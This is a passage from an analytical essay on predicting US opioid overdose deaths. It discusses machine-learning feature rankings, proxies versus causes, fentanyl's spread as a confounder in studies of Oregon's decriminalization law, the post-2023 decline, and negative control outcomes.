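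Smaller areas avoid some of the averaging in county data, but they have very few deaths. Schell and colleagues (2022) predicted overdose deaths in Rhode Island census block groups, which typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. *Area-specific autoencoder spatiotemporal graph neural networks for opioid overdose death prediction* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schell and colleagues first used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and then ranked features with a random forest. LASSO often keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the others, so it may remove the feature that matters before the forest ranks the rest.

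Chen, Yin and colleagues assume 4 overdose deaths per 10,000 people a year in their work on Ohio. At that rate, a neighborhood of 1,500 people would average 0.6 deaths a year, and which neighborhoods have a death in a given year would be largely chance. The researchers recommend areas of at least 30,000 people for predicting death counts. Their features include urine drug test results, which reflect what people take more directly than any census variable does.

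Bozorgi, Porter and colleagues (2021) also worked with block groups in *The Leading Neighborhood-Level Predictors of Drug Overdose*. Their leading features included the share of households on food stamps, the share with incomes below $35,000, the opioid prescription rate, spending on smoking accessories, and access to hospitals and treatment programs. They checked the model with spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole areas rather than scattered neighborhoods, and the error did not rise much. This is better evidence that the model predicts well than the random split in the county study by Deas and colleagues. It does not separate causes from proxies, though, because low income will also predict deaths in the held-out areas if it goes along with a dangerous drug supply in most places.

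Lo-Ciganic, Donohue and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating human services and criminal justice data with claims data*, predicted overdoses for 237,259 people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The team used gradient-boosted trees, the same family of models as XGBoost, with 290 features updated every 30 days. The top five features were age, a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, race, receipt of public benefits and type of Medicaid eligibility. Because everyone lived in the same county, differences in drug supply between counties cannot explain this ranking, although differences between neighborhoods or months still could.

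The model's C-statistic was 0.885, meaning that a randomly chosen month before an overdose got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen month without one 88.5 percent of the time. In a check with one month per person, 45 of the 65 people who overdosed were in the top tenth of risk scores. Nine of the 30 most important features came from social services and criminal justice records, yet adding all 51 features from those records raised the C-statistic only from 0.871 to 0.885. The insurance claims apparently already contained much of the same information. A feature can rank high even if the model would do almost as well without it.

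### What stays on top

| Leading feature | Where it leads | Plausible role |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Deas and colleagues (XGBoost) | A partial cause and a proxy for local decline |
| No vehicle | Deas and colleagues (autoencoder), Tiruwa and colleagues | Mostly a proxy for poverty, perhaps with a small effect |
| Disability | Tiruwa and colleagues | A proxy for poor health and hardship, partly a consequence of drug use |
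| Smoking | Tiruwa and colleagues, Bozorgi and colleagues | A proxy that shares causes with drug use |
| Racial and ethnic shares | Ebrahimi and colleagues, Deas and colleagues (XGBoost) | A proxy for location and history |
| Diagnosed opioid disorder | Black and colleagues, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues | A noisy measure of addiction, which is a cause |
| Age | Black and colleagues, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues | A real difference in risk that no policy can change |

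The roles in the last column are judgments from background knowledge, since none of these studies tested them. Measures of economic hardship recur most reliably. Food stamps, low income, housing costs, public benefits and households without cars each rank near the top of at least one list, and which of them leads depends a good deal on which ones the researchers included.

Unemployment's rank depends on which other features are in the model. It dominated XGBoost's ranking when the other features were twelve census measures, none of which measured health. It fell out of the top four in the data of Tiruwa and colleagues, which include disability, smoking and hypertension. Similarly, Kang, Janakos and Varga (2025), in the ZIP-code study *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Fentanyl-Associated Overdose Deaths in Chicago*, found that disability and poverty predicted more deaths everywhere in the city,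 while their final model did not include unemployment.

Unemployment may be only a proxy, like ball-throwing in Kraemer's example. But the county studies also differ in their years, counties and importance scores, any of which could affect the rankings. Disability might also result from economic decline. Official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work, so a county where many workers have moved onto disability benefits can have a moderate unemployment rate despite severe job losses. Disability would then outrank unemployment because it better measures lost jobs. To find out whether lost jobs cause overdoses, we need studies of plant closures and similar shocks rather than a feature ranking.

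Lack of a vehicle kept its importance better when the features changed. Both county data sets include poverty, and by Kraemer's rule a feature that still matters alongside poverty is not merely a proxy for it. But the poverty rate is a rough measure of hardship, because it counts the people below a line without measuring how far below it they are or for how long. Lack of a vehicle probably adds information about the poorest households, and two rough measures of the same thing can both keep their importance, as the two proxies for U did in the example county model.

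### Where a proxy is enough

In the example county model, X, the pure proxy, is a better guide than Z, the real cause, to where help should go. If a health department has enough naloxone for only a fifth of the counties and picks the fifth with the highest X, their death rates will be 2.5 above average. If it picks the fifth with the highest Z, they will be only 1.4 above average. If it uses the full prediction, 1.6X + Z, they will be about 2.9 above average.

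Consequences of drug use can also help predict opioid deaths. PROVIDENT, a research project in Rhode Island, built a model to predict which neighborhoods would have overdose deaths in the next six months. *Evaluating the predictive performance of different data sources to forecast overdose deaths* compared seven combinations of data sources for such forecasts. The sources included ambulance responses to nonfatal overdoses and records of people leaving jail or prison.

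The researchers and the state health department agreed in advance that the model should pick a fifth of the state's neighborhoods, including at least one in every municipality, and that these should contain at least 40 percent of overdose deaths. *PROVIDENT: Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model* reports that the chosen neighborhoods contained 40.2 percent of deaths in the test periods and 44.1 percent in the later validation periods. That is about twice the share expected from a random choice, though more than half of the deaths still happened elsewhere.

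The team updated the predictions six times between November 2021 and August 2024. According to *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services*, 7.9 percent of neighborhoods were at high predicted risk every time, 18.7 percent in several periods, and 73.4 percent rarely or never. A fixed list would have covered the first group but missed many of the neighborhoods that moved in and out of high predicted risk.

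Good forecasts save lives only if agencies act on them and the help works. PROVIDENT tested this in a randomized trial, whose registry record Syfrah (2021) reproduces. The researchers assigned Rhode Island's 39 cities and towns to two groups. In one group, state agencies and community organizations received the neighborhood predictions and directed resources to the places at highest risk. The other group kept its usual resources and surveillance data but got no predictions. *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, by Skinner, Neill and colleagues, examines how organizations used the online map that displayed the predictions.

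The main outcome was the number of fatal and nonfatal overdoses per 10,000 residents. The trial ended in August 2024, and the team posted results to the registry in April 2026. That month, NDARC's *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026) announced a webinar on the findings by Brandon Marshall, the trial's lead investigator. Neither the announcement nor Syfrah's copy of the record gives the overdose rates for the two groups, so they don't show whether the predictions prevented any overdoses.

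Other evidence on targeted help is mixed. *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs* (Zang, Bessey and colleagues, 2022) simulated the distribution of 10,000 extra naloxone kits a year in Rhode Island. The best strategy, which gave kits to people who inject drugs according to geographic need, averted an estimated 25.3 percent of opioid overdose deaths. NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* describes a large real-world trial that randomly assigned communities to receive help with naloxone, addiction treatment and safer prescribing, either immediately or later. The immediate help did not lower death rates. The trial did not test targeting by prediction, but it suggests that reaching the right places may not be enough.

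The primary care trial described in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* may be able to separate the two problems by comparing three groups of clinics. One group provides usual care, one shows doctors a flag for patients at high predicted risk, and one shows the flag along with prompts that ask the doctor to make or justify a decision. If only the third group improves, showing doctors the prediction was not enough on its own.

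Targeting by proxy can also miss people at risk. In the Allegheny County model, all 974 people in the top 1 percent of predicted risk were White, although 31 percent of the Medicaid beneficiaries were Black. Lo-Ciganic and colleagues call for a thorough check for bias before anyone uses the scores. Part of the gap could reflect a real difference in risk, but a model that relies on diagnoses will also tend to overlook people who have not received the care in which diagnoses are made.

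A proxy is useful only while it tracks the cause. If fentanyl spread to new counties and X no longer followed U, the counties with the highest X would have only average death rates, and the naloxone would go to the wrong places. This matters for models trained on data up to 2022, because opioid deaths have fallen sharply since 2023 and the reasons are unclear. *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (Brown University, 2026) reports that naloxone use did not rise relative to the number of overdoses during the decline, which suggests that something else drove it. A health department can catch this failure by comparing each round of predictions with the deaths that follow, and it can retrain the model without knowing what changed.

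## Fentanyl in the drug supply as an omitted cause

Guo et al. and Deas et al. ranked county features without a measure of how much fentanyl was on sale in each county. A rough measure exists at the state level. When researchers added it to a study of Oregon's drug law, the law's apparent effect on overdose deaths disappeared.

### How fentanyl spread and how researchers track it

Illegally made fentanyl began to spread through the eastern United States around 2013 and took years to reach the West Coast. In *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked its spread using the National Forensic Laboratory Information System, a federal database of drugs that police seize and laboratories identify. For each state and half-year from 2008 to 2022, they calculated the percentage of laboratory reports that were for fentanyl or a related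 substance. They used a percentage instead of a count because police in some states send in far more samples than police in others.

A changepoint method was used to date fentanyl's arrival in each state. The algorithm tries splitting a state's series at every possible date and picks the split that leaves the percentages on each side closest to that side's average. A decision tree would make the same first split if time were its only feature. The algorithm reports a changepoint only if the split improves the fit enough to outweigh a penalty. The earliest changepoints were in New England in the second half of 2014. Washington's came in the second half of 2020 and Oregon's in the first half of 2021, after nearly all other states.

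Each additional percentage point in fentanyl's share of drug seizures was associated with 0.25 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people per half-year. That figure fell to 0.16 when Zoorob and colleagues compared each state with itself over time and removed changes common to all states, and to 0.12 when they also allowed each state its own trend. About half of the raw association may therefore reflect other differences between places and periods. Social conditions don't seem to account for the rest. After adjusting for the sociodemographic features of 40 states, Khezri, Rouhani and colleagues (*Proportion of fentanyl reports in illicit drug seizures and nonfatal overdose*, 2026) still found more emergency visits for opioid overdoses where fentanyl's share of seizures was higher.

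The seizure share is a crude measure, though. Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* that using it means treating police seizures as a random sample of the drugs on sale. But police priorities differ between places and change over time. The share also ignores purity, so a bag that is 5 percent fentanyl counts as much as one that is 25 percent. And a state figure assigns the same value to every county in the state.

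Errors like these limit how much adjustment can achieve. In the example county model, X has no true effect, but adding a seizure measure as noisy as X lowers the coefficient on X only from 1.6 to 0.89, as adding a second proxy does. The coefficient stays above zero because X still carries information about fentanyl that the seizure measure misses.

### Oregon's drug law

On February 1, 2021, Measure 110 made Oregon the first state to decriminalize possession of small amounts of any drug. People caught with heroin or fentanyl faced a $100 fine instead of arrest. Overdose deaths rose 41 percent within a year, compared with 13 percent nationally, according to Scientific American's *Decriminalization Wasn't the Real Culprit in Oregon's Overdose Death Spike*.

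Two early studies reached different conclusions about the law's role. Both used the synthetic control method, which compares Oregon with a weighted average of other states whose earlier death rates matched Oregon's. *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?* (Spencer, 2022) estimated that the law caused 181 additional deaths in 2021, a 23 percent increase. *One-year association of drug possession law change with fatal drug overdose* (Joshi, Rivera and colleagues, 2023) found no statistically significant change. Their estimates are similar, and they disagree mainly about whether a difference of that size could be due to chance. Joshi and colleagues put the average difference at 0.268 deaths per 100,000 people, apparently per month, and Zoorob and colleagues got 0.25 per month when they reproduced a later version of Spencer's analysis.

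Neither study adjusted for fentanyl's arrival, which by the changepoint estimate fell in the same half-year as the law. Zoorob and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two. They arranged death rates in a table with a row for each state and a column for each half-year, and treated Oregon's entries after the law as blank. They then filled in the blanks using matrix completion. This method finds a few patterns over time that can be combined in different mixtures to reproduce every state's death rates, then uses Oregon's mixture to project what its death rates would have been without the law. The estimated effect is the actual death rate minus the projected one. In a second version, they also adjusted the projection for each state's seizure share.

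| Analysis | Without fentanyl | With fentanyl |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2021–2022, deaths per 100,000 per half-year | 1.83 (0.47) | −0.51 (0.61) |
| Oregon, 2021, replication of Spencer, per month | 0.25 (0.07) | 0.09 (0.11) |
| Washington, 2021, replication of Spencer, per month | 0.19 (0.07) | −0.12 (0.16) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors. In a state of about 4.2 million people, 1.83 deaths per 100,000 per half-year is roughly 310 deaths over the two years. After adjusting for fentanyl, the estimate was about 90 fewer deaths than expected, with a 95 percent interval from 289 fewer to 117 more.

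The size of the shift is consistent with omitted-variable bias, the error from leaving out a confounder. In a simple linear model, this bias equals the confounder's effect on the outcome times the difference in the confounder between the groups. The estimate moved by 2.34 deaths, and each percentage point in fentanyl's share of seizures was associated with 0.16 deaths in the adjusted model. To account for the shift, that share would need to have risen about 15 points more in Oregon than in its comparison, which is plausible for a state where fentanyl had just arrived.

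The adjusted estimates are less precise because the law and fentanyl arrived at nearly the same time. If its assumptions hold, the main analysis rules out an effect as large as 1.83. The replication of Spencer's Oregon result does not rule out the original estimate of 0.25, because its adjusted interval runs from −0.11 to 0.31. The study also covers mainly the decriminalization half of Measure 110, since most of the money the law set aside for treatment and other services didn't go out until after August 2022.

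### Did the law change the fentanyl measure?

The adjustment assumes that fentanyl spread through Oregon independently of the law. Keith Humphreys, a psychologist at Stanford, told Scientific American that this is probably wrong, because decriminalization may have made fentanyl easier to get, especially in open-air drug markets. If so, part of the law's effect on deaths came through fentanyl, and adjusting for fentanyl removes that part from the study's estimate.

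Brandon del Pozo, the study's senior author and a former police chief, replied that fentanyl had spread through state after state no matter how aggressively police responded. The timing supports him. The four states bordering Oregon had surges in fentanyl seizures in the same period. *It wasn't here, and now it is. It's everywhere*, an interview study of people who use drugs in Oregon, cites a 94 percent rise in deaths involving illicit fentanyl in the western states between July 2019 and December 2020, before the law took effect. That figure comes from death records, so it doesn't depend on police seizures.

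Drug arrests fell sharply under decriminalization, and Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026) argue in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* that this reduced the number of laboratory reports for drugs other than fentanyl. Suppose police used to send in 100 samples, 20 of them fentanyl, and now send in the same 20 but only 50 of the other 80. Fentanyl's share of seizures would rise from 20 to about 29 percent with no change in the drug supply. At 0.16 deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point, the adjustment would attribute to fentanyl 1.4 deaths per 100,000 that might be due to the law.

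Hall and colleagues estimate about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington from 2021 to 2023. City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People* gives their Oregon estimate as 0.806 deaths per 100,000 (evidently per month), more than twice the unadjusted estimate of Zoorob and colleagues. According to City Journal, an opinion magazine that favors prohibition, the effect remains after adjusting for fentanyl reports per resident or for fentanyl's share of opioid reports. It also appears with the original seizure share once the data include 2023, and the same method shows no comparable rise in California, Nevada or Idaho.

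The lack of a comparable rise next door, where fentanyl was also surging, counts against the view that fentanyl explains everything. But the alternative measures also have weaknesses. If police make fewer arrests, fentanyl reports per resident fall too, which could hide a real increase in fentanyl and make the law's effect look too large. SHADAC, a health data center, lists four states where overdose death rates rose significantly between 2022 and 2024: Oregon, Washington, Alaska and Nevada. Alaska and Nevada had not decriminalized drugs.

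Washington's experience is hard to interpret. Its supreme court struck down the state's possession law in February 2021, and the legislature made possession a misdemeanor that July. Deaths rose faster after that, which del Pozo takes as evidence against blaming decriminalization. Humphreys cautions that the four months without a law were too brief and unusual to conclude much from.

Fentanyl very probably inflated the early estimates, but it is still unclear whether the law itself added deaths. A researcher who looked only at the laws and the deaths could not have noticed the problem.

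### Medical cannabis laws

Such an estimate can change over time, as an earlier debate about cannabis shows. *Medical Cannabis Laws and Opioid Analgesic Overdose Mortality* (Bachhuber et al., 2014) used data up to 2010 and found lower opioid death rates in states with medical cannabis laws. Many people took this as evidence that cannabis was replacing more dangerous painkillers. But when Shover and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis to 2017, states with the laws had higher opioid death rates than expected.

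Fentanyl's spread is a plausible explanation for the reversal. Fentanyl had barely begun to affect deaths by 2010, but by 2017 it had reached much of the East, where a number of states had recently passed medical cannabis laws. An analysis without a fentanyl measure would attribute some of the resulting deaths to the laws. Zoorob and colleagues criticize later research on marijuana laws for the same omission. The reversal alone can't prove this, because the effect of the laws might really have changed. For example, cannabis could replace some prescription pills without helping people who were already using fentanyl. Either way, the 2010 result poorly predicted what happened as more states passed such laws.

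### The decline since 2023

Overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the twelve months to August 2023, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026), which summarizes a white paper published by Johns Hopkins University. The CDC (2026) estimates 67,798 deaths for the twelve months to March 2026, about 40 percent below that peak. County poverty rates and car ownership can't have changed nearly enough in under three years to explain the drop.

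The fall was also largely specific to fentanyl. In *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, a review for the Brookings Institution, Midgette and Reuter (2026) report that deaths involving fentanyl halved in about two years, while deaths not involving it have stayed at 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. A general improvement in living conditions would probably have reduced both. Something must have changed in the fentanyl supply, in how people use the drug, or in how often an exposure kills.

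Vangelov and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that supply underwent a major disruption, possibly tied to Chinese government actions. They combine US and Canadian government data with discussions of the drug market on Reddit. Canada had a similar decline despite very different drug policies, which fits a shared source of supply better than any American program. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* also supports a change in supply, reporting falling concentrations in people starting treatment. Urine tests don't depend on which drugs police seize.

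The purity figures are weaker evidence. Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, reanalyzed the national series for powder seized by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Measured purity doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 percent between July 2022 and September 2023, yet fentanyl deaths fell over those months in every region except the West. Consumer price inflation, which does not directly cause overdoses, had a correlation of 0.63 with overdose deaths, higher than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues reported for purity. Two series that rise and fall over the same few years will often be correlated, even if they do so for unrelated reasons.

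Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that purity alone can't explain the decline in deaths. But part of the mismatch between purity and deaths may come from how purity was measured. In 2023, the DEA told its laboratories to prioritize seizures of at least 800 grams, which tend to be purer. The change could have created some of the apparent rise in purity, and some of the later fall if sampling then returned to normal. Because the national purity data are flawed, whether they match deaths is only weak evidence for or against a supply shock.

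Dahlen and colleagues found that the seizure share fell from 28.8 to 23.2 percent while the opioid death rate halved. At 0.018 deaths per 100,000 per month for each percentage point, that fall accounts for about 340 fewer deaths a month, or only 9.2 percent of the decline. Changes in the drug supply could have contributed more than that, because the seizure share does not measure purity. If dealers sold the same number of bags with half as much fentanyl in each, the share would not change.

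Midgette and Reuter doubt that wider access to naloxone explains much of the fall in deaths. Ambulance calls involving naloxone fell from at least 32,000 a month in 2022 to about 23,000–26,000 by 2025. If this was because bystanders were reviving more people before the ambulance came, the share of patients who had already received naloxone should have risen sharply. It rose only from about 16 to 20 percent, and they attribute much of that rise to better record-keeping. They also point out that Canada made naloxone available in 2016, seven years before Americans could buy it over the counter, yet opioid deaths in the two countries fell at about the same time. They are similarly doubtful about buprenorphine, an addiction medication that more doctors could prescribe from 2023. The number of prescribers grew from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients hardly changed.

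Midgette and Reuter think xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix into fentanyl, may have contributed indirectly to the decline in overdose deaths. The proportion of fentanyl powder that contained it rose from about 20 to almost 40 percent in two years. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, switching to another way of taking the drug, or stopping. Another possibility is that so many heavy users have died, or learned to handle stronger drugs, that fewer people remain at high risk. Midgette and Reuter found little evidence to test this. They call the decline largely a puzzle, even though Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper.

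Dasgupta reports that deaths had already peaked in 45 states by mid-2023, eight of them in 2020. This counts against a single national event in mid-2023 as the cause of the decline. But the declines were steepest in 2024 in every region, so a national change may have accelerated declines that began for local reasons.

### What stable features can still explain

Poverty can contribute to overdose deaths even when a change in the drug supply explains their decline. Suppose two counties have the same drug supply, but the poorer one has 40 deaths per 100,000 people and the richer one has 20. If the fentanyl then becomes half as deadly, the rates fall to 20 and 10. Poverty explains none of the decline but may explain the whole difference between the counties, both before and after it. In the example county model, lowering U by one unit everywhere would reduce deaths by two in every county and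 leave all the importance scores unchanged.

What stable features can't easily explain is a change in which places are worst off. Dasgupta and colleagues give fentanyl deaths per 100,000 people per month for the four census regions:

| Region | July 2022 | September 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | 2.93 | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Northeast | 2.46 | 1.96 | 1.07 |
| South | 1.86 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
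| West | 1.55 | 1.69 | 0.91 |

In the last year of the table, every region's rate fell by nearly half, much like the rates in the two hypothetical counties. But in the fourteen months before that, the Midwest went from the highest rate to almost the lowest, while the West went from the lowest to the second highest. Fentanyl's later arrival in the West explains this better than poverty, disability or car ownership, which did not shift between regions in that time. A forest trained on 2022 data would have learned a regional pattern that was out of date by the end of 2023.

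### Which leading features should track fentanyl's arrival

Any feature that differs between East and West, whatever the reason, will be correlated with when fentanyl arrived. The expectations below are judgments based on general knowledge of where people live, and nobody appears to have tested them on these rankings.

| Feature | Expected link with fentanyl's arrival | Likely distortion in data from before 2020 |
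|---|---|---|
| Asian share | Strong, since many Asian Americans live in western states that fentanyl reached late | Looks protective |
| Total minority share | Moderate, mixing late arrival in the West with earlier arrival in eastern cities | Looks somewhat protective |
| Disability and smoking | Moderate, since both are common in Appalachia, which fentanyl reached early | Look more harmful than they are |
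| No vehicle | Moderate, since it is common in New York City and parts of Appalachia | Looks more harmful than it is |
| Unemployment | Weak and variable, since its geography changes with the economy | Uncertain |
| Age of individual patients | Close to none | Little |

The simplest check is to correlate each feature's state average with the state's changepoint date. This can identify possible proxies but can't confirm them, because neighboring states resemble each other and the fifty states therefore provide far fewer than fifty independent comparisons. Smoking and car ownership shouldn't affect what police laboratories find, so a strong correlation between either and the seizure share would be another warning sign.

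A better check is to refit the model year by year. If the Asian share looked protective only because fentanyl had not yet reached the West, that association should weaken or reverse in data from 2022 and 2023. Minority share always looked protective in Guo and colleagues' data, but those data end in 2021, just as fentanyl was becoming common on the West Coast. Researchers could extend the test with CDC's *Provisional County-Level Drug Overdose Death Counts*, although the CDC still suppresses counts from 1 to 9.

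Researchers could also compare counties only with others in the same state and year. This removes differences in fentanyl supply between states, including any that the seizure share measures badly. If lack of a vehicle still predicted deaths as strongly within states, fentanyl's spread from eastern to western states could not explain the variable's importance. Differences in drug supply within a state still could, for example between a city with an established fentanyl market and a rural county that dealers reached later.

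Adding the seizure share to the forest as another feature is the easiest check to run, but also the easiest to misread. A large drop in a feature's importance would suggest that the feature was a proxy for fentanyl. A small drop would be much weaker evidence that it was not, because a noisy measure removes only part of the bias, as it did for X.

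## Negative control outcomes as a test for proxies

The seizure share is more useful as an outcome than as an extra input to the forest, because a researcher can then check which features predict it. If smoking predicts it, for example, something other than an effect of smoking must link the two, and that link could also explain why smoking predicts overdose deaths. Epidemiologists call an outcome used this way a negative control outcome.

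### The two conditions

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of negative controls to the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who counted specificity as evidence of causation. An exposure that predicts one disease is a more believable cause than one that predicts every disease. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. They borrowed it from laboratory work, where researchers repeat an experiment without the key ingredient to check whether something else is producing the result.

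Lipsitch and colleagues set two conditions for a negative control outcome:

- The feature has no effect on it, direct or indirect.
- It shares the suspected confounder with the outcome of interest.

If the first condition fails, a real effect on the control outcome looks like confounding. If the second fails, a badly confounded feature can pass the test. Schuemie, in *Method Validity*, gives the last digit of a Social Security number as an example of a useless control. Nothing a researcher might study affects that digit, but no confounder affects it either.

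A study can also use negative control exposures, which are variables that cannot affect the outcome but are related to the suspected confounder. Schuemie describes a study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis. The researchers also tested broken arms, concussion and tonsillectomy, none of which they believed caused the disease. Two were statistically significantly associated with it, so the study's other associations may be biased too.

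### Flu vaccines before the flu season

Many observational studies found that older people who got a flu vaccine were far less likely to die during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested this finding on 72,527 people aged 65 and over, followed for eight years. It used deaths before the flu season as a control outcome, because a vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths when no flu is circulating.

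| Period | Risk of death, vaccinated relative to unvaccinated | Risk of hospitalization for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The vaccine appeared most protective before flu season, when there was no flu to prevent. The researchers concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to account for the whole apparent benefit. The gap in death rates probably shrank over the winter because many of the sickest unvaccinated people had already died. If so, even a vaccine that prevented no deaths would give a flu-season figure between 0.39 and 0.74, and the observed 0.56 is about halfway. The vaccine may still have prevented some deaths, because flu causes only a small part of all deaths even in winter, and a bias this large could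 easily hide a modest benefit.

The team also adjusted for the diagnoses in each person's medical records, the usual remedy, but the estimates moved even further from no effect in all three periods. Whatever made the vaccinated group healthier was not in the diagnosis codes, and the main analysis alone would not have revealed the problem.

A control can also support a causal claim. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) describes a study that linked acute stress to a rise in deaths from heart disease but not from cancer, which made general confounding less likely. In another example, diarrhea was slightly more common where *E. coli* concentrations were higher, but so were respiratory symptoms. Confounding therefore probably explains at least part of the link with diarrhea, although *E. coli* may have caused the rest.

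### The test in the example county model

To run the test in the example county model, we add a column N = U + noise, where N is the amount of fentanyl that police laboratories find and the noise is unrelated to anything else. The covariance of N and X is the variance of U, which is 1, and the variance of X is 1.25, so the slope of N on X is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The slope of N on Z is 0 because Z and U are independent. The test therefore flags X, the proxy, but not Z, the real cause, whereas permutation importance was 6.4 for the proxy and 2 for the cause.

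N can also distinguish the two sets of counties that importance scores could not. In the second set, X causes deaths and fentanyl plays no role. If X is also unrelated to the fentanyl supply there, the slope of N on X is 0. N shows only that X tracks fentanyl, so the test still depends on outside knowledge from toxicology that fentanyl kills people.

Noise in the fentanyl measure does much less harm here than it does when a researcher adjusts for the measure:

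| Variance of the noise in N | Slope of N on X | Coefficient on X when the deaths model includes N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.52 |

The true effect of X is 0, and its coefficient without N is 1.6. If N is very noisy, adjusting for it removes almost none of this bias, but the expected slope of N on X is still 0.8. The noise just makes that slope harder to estimate when there are few places.

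Now suppose X has a real effect of 1, so that Y = X + 2U + Z + noise. The slope of deaths on X rises to 2.6, of which 1 is the real effect and 1.6 comes from fentanyl. The slope of N on X is still 0.8, and it would also be 0.8 if X prevented deaths. A flag therefore shows that the association between X and deaths is confounded, but not that X has no effect. Dropping every flagged feature from a list of possible causes could remove real causes.

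A feature that passes this test can still be a proxy. If Z tracked some other unrecorded cause of death, such as a local shortage of ambulances, it would also pass, because N responds only to fentanyl.

### Why cancer and heart deaths are poor controls

Cancer and heart disease deaths are poor controls in opioid research, even though death certificates record them everywhere and they aren't overdoses. They fail both conditions for most county features. Poverty, smoking and disability all plausibly affect these deaths, so the test could flag any of them because of a real effect. The amount of fentanyl in the local drug supply has almost no effect on cancer deaths and probably only a small one on heart disease deaths, so a feature that only tracks fentanyl would pass.

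Early research on medical cannabis laws may have given false reassurance. In *Medical Cannabis Laws and Opioid Analgesic Overdose Mortality in the United States*, Bachhuber, Saloner and colleagues (2014) estimated that opioid death rates were 24.8 percent lower in states with such laws. They repeated the analysis for two causes of death without strong links to cannabis use. Death rates were 1.4 percent higher for heart disease and 1.8 percent lower for septicemia, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers took this to mean that broader changes in health could not explain the lower opioid death rates.

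That conclusion is reasonable, but a change in opioid prescribing or in the illegal drug market could affect overdoses without affecting heart deaths. The association later reversed to a 22.7 percent increase, according to Recovery Research Institute's *Proceed with caution*. Nguyen, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *Recreational and Medical Cannabis Legalization and Opioid Prescriptions and Mortality*, found no discernible association between cannabis laws and fatal opioid overdoses from 2006 to 2020. If the original result was confounded, the controls failed to detect the confounding. Another of Bachhuber and colleagues' checks, which allowed each state its own trend, was a better warning. The estimate shrank from 24.8 to 17.9 percent, and its confidence interval just included zero.

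Septicemia has a further problem, because injecting drugs can cause it. If cannabis laws reduced opioid injection, they would reduce septicemia deaths too, and the first condition would fail.

*Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, a study of 351 Massachusetts municipalities from 2013 to 2018, used cancer deaths differently. Opioid death rates grew more slowly after the state let pharmacies dispense naloxone under a standing order. The researchers checked this result by dividing the opioid death rate by the cancer death rate. The annual rate ratio was 0.85, close to the 0.84 to 0.87 in their other checks, and they concluded that changes in the health system did not explain the slowdown. But cancer death rates usually change slowly, so dividing by them would hardly alter a six-year trend. The check could not have detected a change in the fentanyl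 supply, which was growing fast in New England at the time.

### Better controls for opioid deaths

Fentanyl's share of drug seizures clearly meets the second condition, since the amount of fentanyl on sale directly affects it. Whether it meets the first depends on the feature. Smoking, disability and car ownership have no obvious way to change the mix of drugs that laboratories identify. Unemployment might increase demand for cheap, strong drugs and so affect what dealers sell, and treatment places could reduce that demand. The seizure share fails the first condition for drug laws, because they change whom the police arrest and therefore which drugs reach the laboratory, as the dispute over Oregon showed.

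The seizure share also tests for only one confounder. A feature could pass this test and still be a proxy for poverty or poor emergency care.

Deaths before the flu season work as a negative control because the vaccine could not yet have an effect, while the difference in health between the groups remained. Overdose deaths from before fentanyl arrived don't work in the same way, because the confounder was absent and any real effect of poverty or car ownership could still operate. This year's poverty rate cannot have caused deaths in 2012, but it is close to the county's 2012 rate, which could have, because poverty rates change slowly.

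Earlier deaths therefore fail both conditions when the suspected confounder is fentanyl, but they are still useful for comparison. Suppose X is a stable county feature that is correlated, because of geography, with where fentanyl later arrives. If X is a pure proxy, the slope of deaths on X is 0 before fentanyl and 1.6 afterwards. If X has a real effect of 1, the slope goes from 1 to 2.6. The slope before fentanyl then estimates the real effect, and the increase is the part due to fentanyl.

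This works only if the real effect stays constant and X is unrelated to the earlier drug supply. Both assumptions are doubtful. Living without a car might matter more when the local drug can stop a person's breathing within minutes. Before fentanyl, people died from heroin and prescription pills, which were also more common in some places than others. The comparison would be more convincing within a single year, such as 2017, when fentanyl was common in New England but had barely reached the West Coast, because nationwide changes would then affect the result less.

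| Control outcome | Can county features affect it? | Does fentanyl affect it? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
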